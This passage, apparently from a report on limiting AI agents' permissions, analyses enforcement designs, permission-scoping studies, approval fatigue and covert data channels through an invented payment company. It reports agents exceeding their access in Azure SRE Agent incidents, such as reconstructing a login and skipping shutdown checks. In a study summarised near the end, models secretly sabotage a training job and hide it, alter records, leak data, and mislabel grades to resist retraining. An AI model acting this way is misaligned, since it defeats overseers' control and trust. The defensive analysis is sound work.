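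The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before it runs. For example, a security team can require that the agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval, and the checker rejects any program that might do so. This check also works against a hostile planner if the security team wrote the rule. The extension can also use a language model to derive requirements from the user's request, but these are less dependable because a hostile model could leave one out.

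The protection a restriction gives also depends on who triggers it. In one of Dongol's examples, the enforcement point withdraws the agent's web access as soon as the agent reads an outside email. In another, the plan includes a request for the withdrawal. A hostile planner would leave that request out, but it cannot prevent an automatic withdrawal. Even an automatic withdrawal may come too late, because the planner could send confidential data before it opens any email. Against a hostile planner, the software should cut off outgoing channels when the agent reads something confidential. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends this rule for agents near industrial control systems. The restriction must also last as long as the agent can remember what it read.

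### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud services and can repair them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. After a year of using the agent in production, two of its engineers wrote *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), which describes four incidents and the redesign that followed.

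In an early test, the agent's short-lived access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, expired. The runtime was supposed to supply the agent's credentials, but the agent instead read the runtime's source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use.

On another occasion, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the screenshot there. The screenshot was only a test image, but a real one could have contained customer data.

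During one investigation, the agent found a customer's credential in a code repository. It copied the credential into its report and its stored memory, and added a reminder in the memory not to use it. Nobody would think to replace the credential in either place.

The most disruptive incident involved a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware. The agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting one down. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and it shut the machine down without completing the remaining checks.

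None of these incidents involved an attacker. Mehta and Agarwal concluded that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, by accident or through malice, so they moved the controls out of the agent's reach.

#### The separate virtual machine

The agent's tools and any code the model writes now run in their own virtual machine, while the runtime that manages the model, the rules and the credentials stays outside it. In the original design, everything shared one computer, so the agent could inspect or disable the software meant to control it. Now the agent can install programs and change files inside the virtual machine, but it cannot reach that software. The virtual machine also blocks outgoing connections by default.

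This layer addresses the screenshot incident because uploading an image to an unapproved service now fails. It also partly addresses the GitHub incident because the agent can no longer read the source code it used to reconstruct the login. Both protections work against a hostile planner if the runtime treats the model's output as a request and never as a command with its own authority.

#### Credentials behind a proxy

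Microsoft keeps working credentials out of the virtual machine, because isolation would achieve less with them inside. It gives the tools there a substitute, a string of characters that is useless on its own. When a tool makes a request, a proxy (software that passes requests on to other systems) checks the substitute and adds a real, short-lived credential before forwarding the request. Each substitute works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so permission to push code to one repository does not work for another.

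The proxy addresses the rest of the GitHub incident by moving login and token renewal outside the virtual machine. It resembles Dennis and Van Horn's list, since each substitute refers to one thing and permits one use of it. A hostile planner cannot steal a credential for later use, but it can still request every operation that the rules allow.

The proxy would not have prevented the incident with the memorised credential, because that credential was ordinary text in a file the agent had permission to read. Mehta and Agarwal want to filter secrets out of tool results before the model sees them, but in August 2026 Microsoft was only piloting this internally. The filter also protects only secrets it recognises.

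#### Approval rules

In the shutdown incident, the agent used valid authority to take the wrong action. Under Microsoft's current production rule, the agent can read freely, needs a person's approval for every change and cannot delete anything. An approval policy already existed during the incident, but it did not cover the path the agent took to the shutdown, so complete mediation, one of the four conditions, failed.

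Mehta and Agarwal find the production rule too crude because it treats restarting a test machine like shutting down a critical one. They are building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would go ahead without human involvement. They describe this as the least settled part of the design. A block on deletions holds even if the planner is adversarial, but a score can be wrong, especially if the planner supplies some of the evidence.

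#### Authority that depends on the caller

Several people with different permissions may share one agent. If the agent always uses its own permissions, a junior user can have it do things they are not allowed to do themselves, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Azure SRE Agent now sets its tools, memory, reachable systems and credentials according to the caller's role before the model starts work. The environment can reduce the caller's authority, but the agent can never increase it.

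None of the four incidents involved borrowed authority, so this layer addresses a risk the engineers foresaw. It limits what a hostile planner can do while working for a junior user. But when an administrator calls the planner, it can misuse the administrator's delegated authority.

#### Remaining gaps

The engineers admit that they still find gaps. They recently discovered that the agent could take an action blocked in one tool by using another channel that bypassed the check. They also found that an outside tool server could expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol connecting it to the agent could not detect the change. Microsoft has closed both gaps, but each had broken a condition of the guarantee even though the rules themselves looked sound.

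The surrounding software has also had ordinary security faults. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records that faulty authentication in the product's gateway let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the same fault, gives a publication date of 3 April, more than four months before the engineers described their design.

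Customers' settings may add another weakness. *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026), a blog post based on a conference talk, reports that an agent's sub-agents share its identity, but a customer can set each one either to wait for review or to act autonomously. A customer who relies on review would need to check that an action blocked pending review in one sub-agent cannot go ahead through another.

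## How much authority can be removed before useful work stops?

If the invented company took away its agent's payment tool, even a hostile planner could not misdirect a payment, but the company could not pay its suppliers either. The company has to leave the agent enough authority for its work and remove the rest, so it must know in advance which permissions the work requires.

### Levels of restriction

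A company can cut an agent's authority at six levels. The table gives one limit at each level and shows what a hostile planner could still do under that limit alone. An argument is a value the planner supplies with a tool call, such as a payment amount.

| Level | Limit on the invented company's agent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Role | It has accounting tools but no payroll tools | Misusing any accounting tool during any task |
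| Task | It has no payment tool while it answers a supplier's query | Misusing whatever the query does require |
| Tool | It can pay a filed invoice but has no general transfer tool | Paying a forged invoice that is on file |
| Argument | It can pay at most 5,000 euros, to accounts in signed contracts | Paying a contracted supplier twice |
| Data returned | A lookup returns one supplier's bank details, not the whole file | Leaking that supplier's details |
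| Duration | Its payment credential expires after ten minutes | Misdirecting payments for ten minutes |

Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should authorise each tool call separately. Their description of a call includes its operation, target, arguments and time, as well as the scope of the delegated task. A login that only identifies the agent doesn't specify any of these details.

Argument limits can be very precise, but someone has to write them. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules for a trip-recommending agent would have to list every destination and landmark. Its system instead records an agent's tool calls during a trial period and derives rules from them, such as accepting only email addresses at the company's own domain. It also learns which sequences of calls are normal. The paper assumes that nothing misleading happens during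 the trial, but an adversarial planner could make an unusual call look routine. The learned rules may also block a legitimate call that never came up during the trial.

Another option is to write rules about consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies plain-language rules for people with no professional software background, covering spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Such a rule is easier to write than a list of permitted arguments, but software must work out which tool calls count as spending or sending.

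### Granting too much or too little

A company can mistakenly leave its agent with permissions the task does not need, or remove permissions the task needs. Unnecessary permissions are harder to notice than missing ones because they do not stop any work.

One way to find an unnecessary permission is to remove it and see whether the agent can still finish its task. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for coding agents. It compares a run that has all the permissions a project's rules request with a run that lacks one of them, and reports that permission if both runs succeed. The result applies only to the task tested. The invented company's agent might work for months without its foreign-currency payment tool, then need it when the first foreign invoice arrives.

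### Noyan's measurements

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both errors on 600 written office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label lists the minimum permissions it requires, out of 15 that include reading a database, making web requests and sending email outside the company. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk, with four counting 3 points each, eight counting 2 and three counting 1, so an agent with all 15 holds 31 points.

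The design has three layers, and the agent receives a permission only if all three allow it. Role limits give each department a fixed set of permissions. A task classifier, which is a small language model, predicts which permissions a task needs from its description. Fixed prohibitions then prevent the agent from holding certain risky pairs of permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

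The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and the riskiest permissions need the highest scores. Noyan recommends thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three levels of risk, from highest to lowest. The table compares the results at these thresholds with those of an agent that always holds all 15 permissions.

| Limits in force | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
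|---|---|---|
| Role limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limits, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% | 23% |

Role limits removed little because a department's permissions have to cover everything anyone in the department might do. The classifier removed 78% of the permissions that the role limits had left. Adding role limits to the classifier changed the outcome on only two tasks, both times by removing a permission the task required. Role limits are still useful because they cap what the classifier can grant if somebody tampers with the task description.

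The classifier alone left little unnecessary authority to remove. An average task kept 4.89 of the 31 points, and only 0.53 of those were for permissions it did not need. Tightening the classifier further therefore did more harm than good. Setting the threshold to 0.8 for every permission cut the unnecessary part from 0.53 to 0.42 points but raised the share of tasks denied a needed permission from 21% to 27%.

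Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use. The classifier had to deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of the permissions it granted had to be necessary, averaged across the 15 types. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that Noyan tested in the same role, denied needed permissions on 11% of tasks at its standard setting but granted unnecessary ones on 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same thresholds.

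If the 21% rate applied to the invented company's 200 daily payments, 42 would stall. At three minutes each, handling them would take a person about two hours a day. The real number would probably be lower, because paying invoices is repetitive and the company could set the permissions once by hand. Noyan's tasks are closer to the work of a general office assistant, and because there were only 100 of them, the rate for such work could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

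Finer permissions might help more than a better classifier. Database reading accounted for 34% of the weighted unnecessary permissions, because one permission covered both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan suggests splitting that permission by sensitivity. In another experiment, a fixed list of approved cases replaced the classifier's decision on external email. This reduced wrongful denials from 21% to 18% of tasks and made the grants more accurate.

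These results come from a synthetic company and involve no live agent. Nobody tried to complete the tasks with the permissions that remained. Every task was legitimate, so the experiment did not test the classifier against misleading descriptions. An adversarial planner cannot influence a description that a person wrote before it started, but it could write misleading ones for other agents. The score also counts permissions rather than harm. Permission to read a database counts for 3 points whether or not the data is sensitive, and a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

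### Noyan's test of a backstop

The prohibitions are a backstop in case the classifier fails. One rule bars an agent that can read the database from making web requests, since it could use the two together to leak records. The data analysis department is exempt because its work sometimes requires both. Similar rules cover database access combined with external email, and access to uploaded files combined with web requests.

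While the classifier worked, the prohibitions had no effect, because the classifier never granted a pair that they forbade. The exemptions were essential. When Noyan applied the two database rules to every department, the rules removed a permission on 7 of the 100 test tasks, and six of those tasks needed it.

Noyan then considered an attacker bypassing the classifier, leaving only the role limits and the prohibitions. Three departments lost web requests, which cut the weighted permissions by 11.5% in both Engineering and Security and by 13.6% in Data and Analytics. It also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. The other three departments lost no permissions or tasks.

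Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in a forbidden pair, so they posed no risk of the kind the rules address. A department's role limits often include both permissions, so the rule removed web requests even from tasks that would never have read the database or an uploaded file. Noyan proposes refusing one permission only after the agent has used the other, but did not test this. It should block far fewer legitimate tasks, but the enforcement point would have to work throughout the run, whereas an agent cannot use a permission it never received.

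Noyan concludes that evaluators should test a backstop with the layers in front of it switched off. With every layer working, the prohibitions would have seemed useless, and the test would not have measured how much legitimate work they block when the company has to rely on them.

### Unnecessary use of powerful tools

An agent may pick a more powerful tool than the task requires, even when every tool on its list has a legitimate use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often eleven models did this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three with more authority, and any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the task is to record an employee's new manager. A standard tool makes the change through the personnel system with its usual checks, while a more powerful one writes directly to the database.

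The standard tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the standard ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors caused much of the use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two. A brief outage could therefore lead an agent to use authority it had not used for weeks.

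Ordinary safety training did not stop models from choosing more powerful tools than they needed. After one such training run, a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 42% to 7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed specifically at choosing less powerful tools worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

The scenarios used simulated tools and ended after five turns, and several of the developers have since released newer models. *FORTIS* (2026) ran a related test on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using ordinary documentation that didn't label how much authority each option carried. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), over-privilege was still substantial, and it increased when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience.

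In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose better when told how powerful each tool is. They ran eight models on the same 544 scenarios, adding a note to each tool's description that gave its type of authority and rated its power from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the notes halved the rate of over-privileged choices, from 38% to 19%. Notes about response times, which have nothing to do with authority, did not reduce the rate for any model.

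But the notes mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Agents tended to try each standard tool once and then switch to a powerful one, although retrying any standard tool would have worked. The notes were more effective when combined with an instruction to use the least authority and retry after errors. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 19% with neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used powerful tools even without the notes or the instruction, but it usually stopped at the errors and reported failure, so it completed only 20% of the scenarios.

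A hostile planner can ignore both the notes and the instruction. In these scenarios the company could withhold the powerful tools, since the standard ones were always enough. That is harder in real work, because an agent occasionally needs a powerful tool and the company may not know when.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes lending an agent extra authority when it needs it. The paper cites the 544-scenario study as evidence that agents often use more authority than necessary, and argues that planners rarely see how much authority each option would require.

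Under their proposal, an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can request more within limits its owner sets. A ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, however much of its budget the agent offers. Trusted software called the issuer grants each extra permission as a lease. The issuer takes the permission back when the lease expires, the planner returns it early, or the agent's budget runs out.

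The agent pays for extra permissions by the minute. In the illustrative version, read permission costs 1 unit, write permission 3 and admin permission 9. The issuer multiplies the price by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The example forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the base price, and an agent with two pays 3 times. The issuer refuses to grant the third. It also raises the price for an agent that makes many requests in a short time.

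The issuer records which permissions a session has held. An agent that has read confidential data cannot gain an outside channel by giving up its read permission, because the data may still be in its memory. This rule also hinders some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public project, which would need a special exception.

A short simulation shows how the rules might work for a coding agent with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. To repair a program, the agent borrows permission to read the code, adds permission to write once it has found the fault, and returns both when it finishes. This uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second run, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private projects before it has too few units left for a ninth,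 but the ceiling stops it from publishing anything.

The issuer can enforce a limit on extra authority even if the planner is hostile. The total base price of the agent's permissions, counted for each minute it holds them, cannot exceed its starting budget plus refills and owner-approved top-ups. Without top-ups, an agent with a full budget has at most 600 + 5×60 = 900 units for an hour, enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour at the base price. This assumes that the agent can act only through permissions the issuer controls and that the company has labelled sensitive data and outside channels correctly. Revoking a permission may also take a short time, during which the agent can exceed the limit.

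The proposal limits how much authority the agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it does in that time. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can disclose data in seconds, and recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Their simulation uses numbers they chose for illustration, so it can't show how often a real budget would interrupt useful work. The experiments with notes on tools tested the effect of showing planners a cost, but didn't enforce a budget.

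### Approval fatigue

When an agent lacks a permission, a person can grant it during the task. This allows work that a strict limit would stop, but it protects the company only if the person considers each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of the coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

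Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than developers at work.

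Users review the agent's plans more closely than its individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual requests. A company may therefore get better decisions by asking users to approve a whole piece of work rather than each command. The elastic proposal similarly combines repeated requests into one. In its simulated attack, the owner sees a single request for access to 22 private projects, which looks suspicious for an agent whose task is to summarise reported problems.

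Frequent permission requests also lead people to grant more standing authority. By June 2026, almost half of the coding agent's active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as letting it run any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Overly tight limits can therefore leave an agent with more authority than moderate limits would.

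Anthropic cited these findings when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works poorly. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Because the check relies on a model's judgement, it is closer to monitoring than to a permission limit. In its March report, Anthropic reported that an earlier version had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

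### Permissions in practice

Companies tend to be more confident about their agents' permissions than their practices justify. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The others relied on broad standing permissions, and some never reviewed them. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. The news site TechInformed reported that 65% of respondents to the same survey said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, including 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did significant damage.

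*Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes agents that often exceed their intended permissions during routine work. Only 8% of respondents to an Alliance survey said their agents never do so. This usually happens because the company granted more access than it meant to, or wrote down a limit that no software enforces, rather than because the agent broke through an enforcement point. When an agent goes beyond its scope, 38% of organisations require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically, according to the Alliance.

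Security companies paid for some of this research. Cequence sells protection for AI agents, and Zenity, another security company, commissioned the Alliance's report on agents that exceed their permissions. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents may differ on what counts as exceeding permissions. This makes the figures weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, but better evidence of how companies grant permissions, since respondents had little reason to understate their own precautions.

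*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only about a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Fear of disrupting useful work may explain much of this gap. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten permissions once they understand an agent better, but "that day rarely comes".

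Some agents keep their permissions after their work has ended. Cequence Security reports that organisations had paused indefinitely or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these left working credentials behind. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations have a formal process for retiring agents. Making credentials expire unless somebody renews them would remove this authority without stopping any useful work.

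## What harm is still possible within legitimate permissions?

An agent can use the permissions its task requires to do that task badly or against its purpose. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers and has only the permissions it needs for that job. If it can pay a genuine invoice, it may also be able to pay it twice.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program and has already blocked all unauthorised access. The program can still harm the customer by doing its work badly or by leaking the data it receives. An AI agent can also cause harm through a series of individually harmless steps, or by producing work, such as code, that later runs with someone else's authority.

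### Permission and authority

A list of an agent's permissions does not show everything the agent can cause. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can cause others to do. In one example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file. Bob does not, but he can send Alice messages. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file.

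A company's agent that has no tool for editing records can still change them if a clerk makes whatever changes it requests by email. In Miller's terms, the agent has authority over the records without permission to edit them. Miller finds it unclear whether the classic rule of least privilege means "least permission" or "least authority", and considers the difference enormous.

An agent's exact authority is usually impractical to calculate, because it depends on how every person and program the agent can act through will behave. Miller therefore recommends calculating an upper limit. The simplest method is to follow the connections. For example, if the agent can email a clerk who can edit supplier records, it might be able to change a supplier's account number. This method catches every route through the system's official channels, but it raises false alarms because it assumes that everyone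 will do whatever anyone asks.

A more precise estimate accounts for behaviour that the company can rely on. For example, the record software might reject a new account number until a second employee has called the supplier to confirm it, so an email to the clerk is not enough to change the record. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their limits.

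### Wrong but permitted actions

An agent can do harm with a single permitted call. The payment agent might pay an inflated invoice, or delay a payment until the supplier stops delivering. The Azure agent had valid authority to shut down a virtual machine, and did so before finishing its safety checks.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the term "intent violation" for permitted actions that are unrelated or contrary to the task the user delegated. Software can block such an action only if someone has expressed the task's purpose as a rule it can check. Software can easily check a rule against paying the same invoice number twice, but a rule against paying more than the goods are worth is much harder to check because the software would need to know their value.

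Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program, and nobody can yet certify that a language model will always do its job properly. Bad work does at least produce wrong results, such as a double payment on a bank statement, which the customer can use as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak of confidential data usually leaves no sign.

### Harmless steps that add up

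The payment agent may need to read confidential contracts and email suppliers. If it reads one supplier's contract and emails the prices to a competitor, a system that checks each call separately will allow both steps. *ChainCaps* (2026) cites a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

*ChainCaps* proposes attaching a list of allowed destinations to each piece of data. When an agent combines several pieces, the result may go only to destinations allowed for all of them. Suppose a contract may go to the finance and legal teams, while a delivery schedule may go to the finance team and the supplier. A summary of both may go only to the finance team. Each further step can shorten the list but never add to it, so the agent cannot get around these restrictions by rewriting the data.

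Controlling where data goes does not limit how much an agent can learn by combining it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that reads a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and infers a relationship that no single source reveals. They therefore want "aggregation bounds", which would limit the total information an agent uses to what its task requires.

Surapani and colleagues found the largest gap in aggregation bounds. They rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements for authorising agents. For each of the other six requirements, at least one family offered substantial or complete coverage within its intended scope. Only two families covered aggregation bounds, and only partially. Those two track how information flows or record where it came from, which shows which sources contributed to an answer but not what the answer reveals.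 The ratings cover only the literature they reviewed, up to mid-2026.

Money is easier to limit than information because software can add up payments, though somebody still has to set a limit on the total. A maximum price is enough for an agent that books a single flight, but not for the invented company's agent, which makes about 200 payments a day.

### Least autonomy

Permissions that are harmless on their own can also become dangerous when combined across several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find these combinations before the agents start work, with the aim of limiting each agent's "autonomy", which includes its own permissions and those of the agents it can influence.

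The method first measures how far apart two actions are in the organisation. It arranges the company as a tree, with divisions, departments, teams and individual resources on successively lower levels. The distance between actions on two different resources is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at level 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, F is 1.75 for the most important pairs. Two such resources are 0.875 apart if they are in different divisions. They are about 0.219 apart if they are in the Finance and Engineering departments of the same division, and about 0.055 apart if they are in two different Finance teams.

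The method then maps which agents can influence others, either by writing something they read or by communicating with them directly. It links two agents only if the greatest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold set by the company. The method cautiously assumes that an agent might be able to use every permission held by the agents it can reach through these links.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

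- no agent can reach, directly or through others, two actions that are further apart than a set budget;
- the company has explicitly authorised every link;
- no linked agents can combine their permissions in a forbidden way, such as one agent influencing the agent that approves its requests.

Parisel's example uses a threshold of about 0.219 and a budget of 0.5. One agent requests the release of a resource and writes the supporting evidence. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the request. Both agents stay within the budget, but the method flags the pair because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request.

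At the invented company, the payment agent might similarly write notes for a second agent that approves large payments. If both agents work only within the finance department of Parisel's example, their actions are at most 2 × 2^−5, or 0.0625, apart. This is below the threshold of 0.219, so the method would miss the problem. A lower threshold would catch it, but the company would also have more links to review.

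The method also doesn't account for the order or number of actions, so it treats one payment the same as a hundred. Its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and data integrity but not financial loss. Parisel presents it as a way to find combinations that deserve review, and demonstrates it only on an invented organisation.

### Information leaving through permitted channels

Lampson's "confinement problem" is the difficulty of running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Others are harder to spot. An owner who charges for the program must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read a message in the changing speed of the system.

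Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the program needs it for its work. The program's effect on the computer's speed is a covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information.

The payment agent can also leak data through the legitimate channels it needs. Each payment sends the supplier an amount, a date and a short reference. If the planner can write the reference freely, it can include a customer's account number, which a dishonest supplier can read on a bank statement.

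Lampson's remedy is "masking", in which the caller determines everything the program sends through such a channel. The company's payment software could take the amount from the approved order, copy the reference from the invoice and send all payments at a fixed hour. The planner would then choose only which invoices to pay that day.

Even the choice of when to pay an invoice can carry a little information. If the planner can pay each of ten invoices from one supplier either today or tomorrow, it can produce 2^10 (1,024) patterns, enough to convey any three-digit number. A 20-digit account number would take 67 such choices. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative to closing them, if the customer can accept a small leak.

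Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing legitimate channels barely affects a system's efficiency but closing covert ones slows it unreasonably. Masking legitimate channels may hinder an AI agent more than Lipner's conclusion suggests. It works well for payments, which consist of a few fixed fields, but an agent that answers suppliers' questions has to write its own text.

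### Work that later runs with someone else's authority

Suppose the invented company asks its agent to write a program that matches payments to invoices at the end of each month. The finance director runs the program from an account that can also open the payroll. If the planner has hidden an instruction in it to copy the payroll, the program will do so with the director's permissions, even though the agent never had access to the payroll and its own credentials may have expired weeks earlier.

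Ordinary notes can lead an agent to do harm without giving it any new access. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes attacks in which files saved during one session mislead an agent in a later one. In one case, a false status in a saved file leads the agent to tell customers that a problem no longer exists. The attackers here are outsiders, but a hostile planning agent could leave a misleading file itself.

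The company can limit the damage by giving the monthly program its own account that can only read payments and invoices. This protects the payroll, but the program can still report that a false payment matches a genuine invoice.

### Simulated misuse of granted access

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, published by Anthropic in July 2026) examined how models from six developers used access they already had. In three scenarios, an AI system played the other people and supplied the tools, and each model went through each scenario 20 times. A fourth experiment asked models to grade transcripts, with 90 calls per model under each condition. The table gives selected results.

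| Scenario | Misuse counted | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Running a training job | Secretly changing the job | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 1, ten other models 0 |
| Closing down a start-up | Altering records to hide evidence | DeepSeek V4 20 of 20 runs, Grok 4.3 19, GPT-5.5 13, Claude Opus 4.8 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0 |
| Handling a disputed safety result | Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7 3 of 20 runs, six models 1 each, six models 0 |
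| Grading another model's behaviour | Giving a wrong label | Claude Mythos Preview 85.6% of calls, Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%, GPT-5.5 11.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1% |

The training job was supposed to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected and the team overruled it. Gemini then saved a file of zeros where the job would look for its settings. The job later ran and reported success but removed nothing. Gemini left the change out of its summary and admitted it only when the project lead asked direct questions. Most models also interfered openly in some runs, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20.

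In the start-up scenario, the founder wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The models that altered the records were following his instructions, so these results show harmful obedience rather than models pursuing hostile aims of their own. In another run, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn investors, although he had told it to stop.

The disputed safety result shows the difference between permission and authority. Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading claim about a model's safety. The system blocked its email to outside auditors and did not let it post in a channel shared with other companies. Claude gave evidence to a hesitant employee and drafted a question, which she posted in that channel. The table does not include indirect disclosures like this one.

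In the grading experiment, a model read transcripts of another model refusing an instruction and labeled whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The table shows wrong labels given after the grader learned that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away. When the other label would help do this instead, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 74.4% to 3.3%. The graders could only choose a label, but a wrong one could still affect how a developer trained its next model. All the refusals came from a Claude model defending values that Claude models tend to share, so the experiment does not fairly compare developers.

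Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates cannot show how often agents misuse their access in real offices. A low rate may only mean that nobody found the situation in which that model would fail. Even within one scenario, 20 runs give an imprecise estimate. Misuse in 11 of 20 runs is consistent with a true rate from 34% to 74%, and no misuse in 20 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 16%.

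The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario. It secretly changed the job in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion mattered. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Spending caps on the payment agent

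Suppose the example company lets its agent pay at most 5,000 euros at a time and 300,000 euros a day, and only to approved payees. The payment software enforces these limits, and the agent cannot change them or the list of payees.

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros a payment | One very large false payment | Sixty false payments of 5,000 euros in a day |
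| 300,000 euros a day | A larger total loss through payments that day | 100,000 euros of false payments on top of a normal day's bills |
| Approved payees only | Payments to an unknown account | Overpaying a supplier, or paying a dishonest one for nothing |

In the worst case, the agent stops paying genuine bills and sends the full daily limit of 300,000 euros to a dishonest supplier on the list. An agent trying to avoid complaints would keep paying the usual 200,000 euros of bills, which leaves 100,000 euros a day for false payments. The company could reduce this margin to 20,000 euros by lowering the daily limit to 220,000 euros, but that would also block some genuine payments on busy days.

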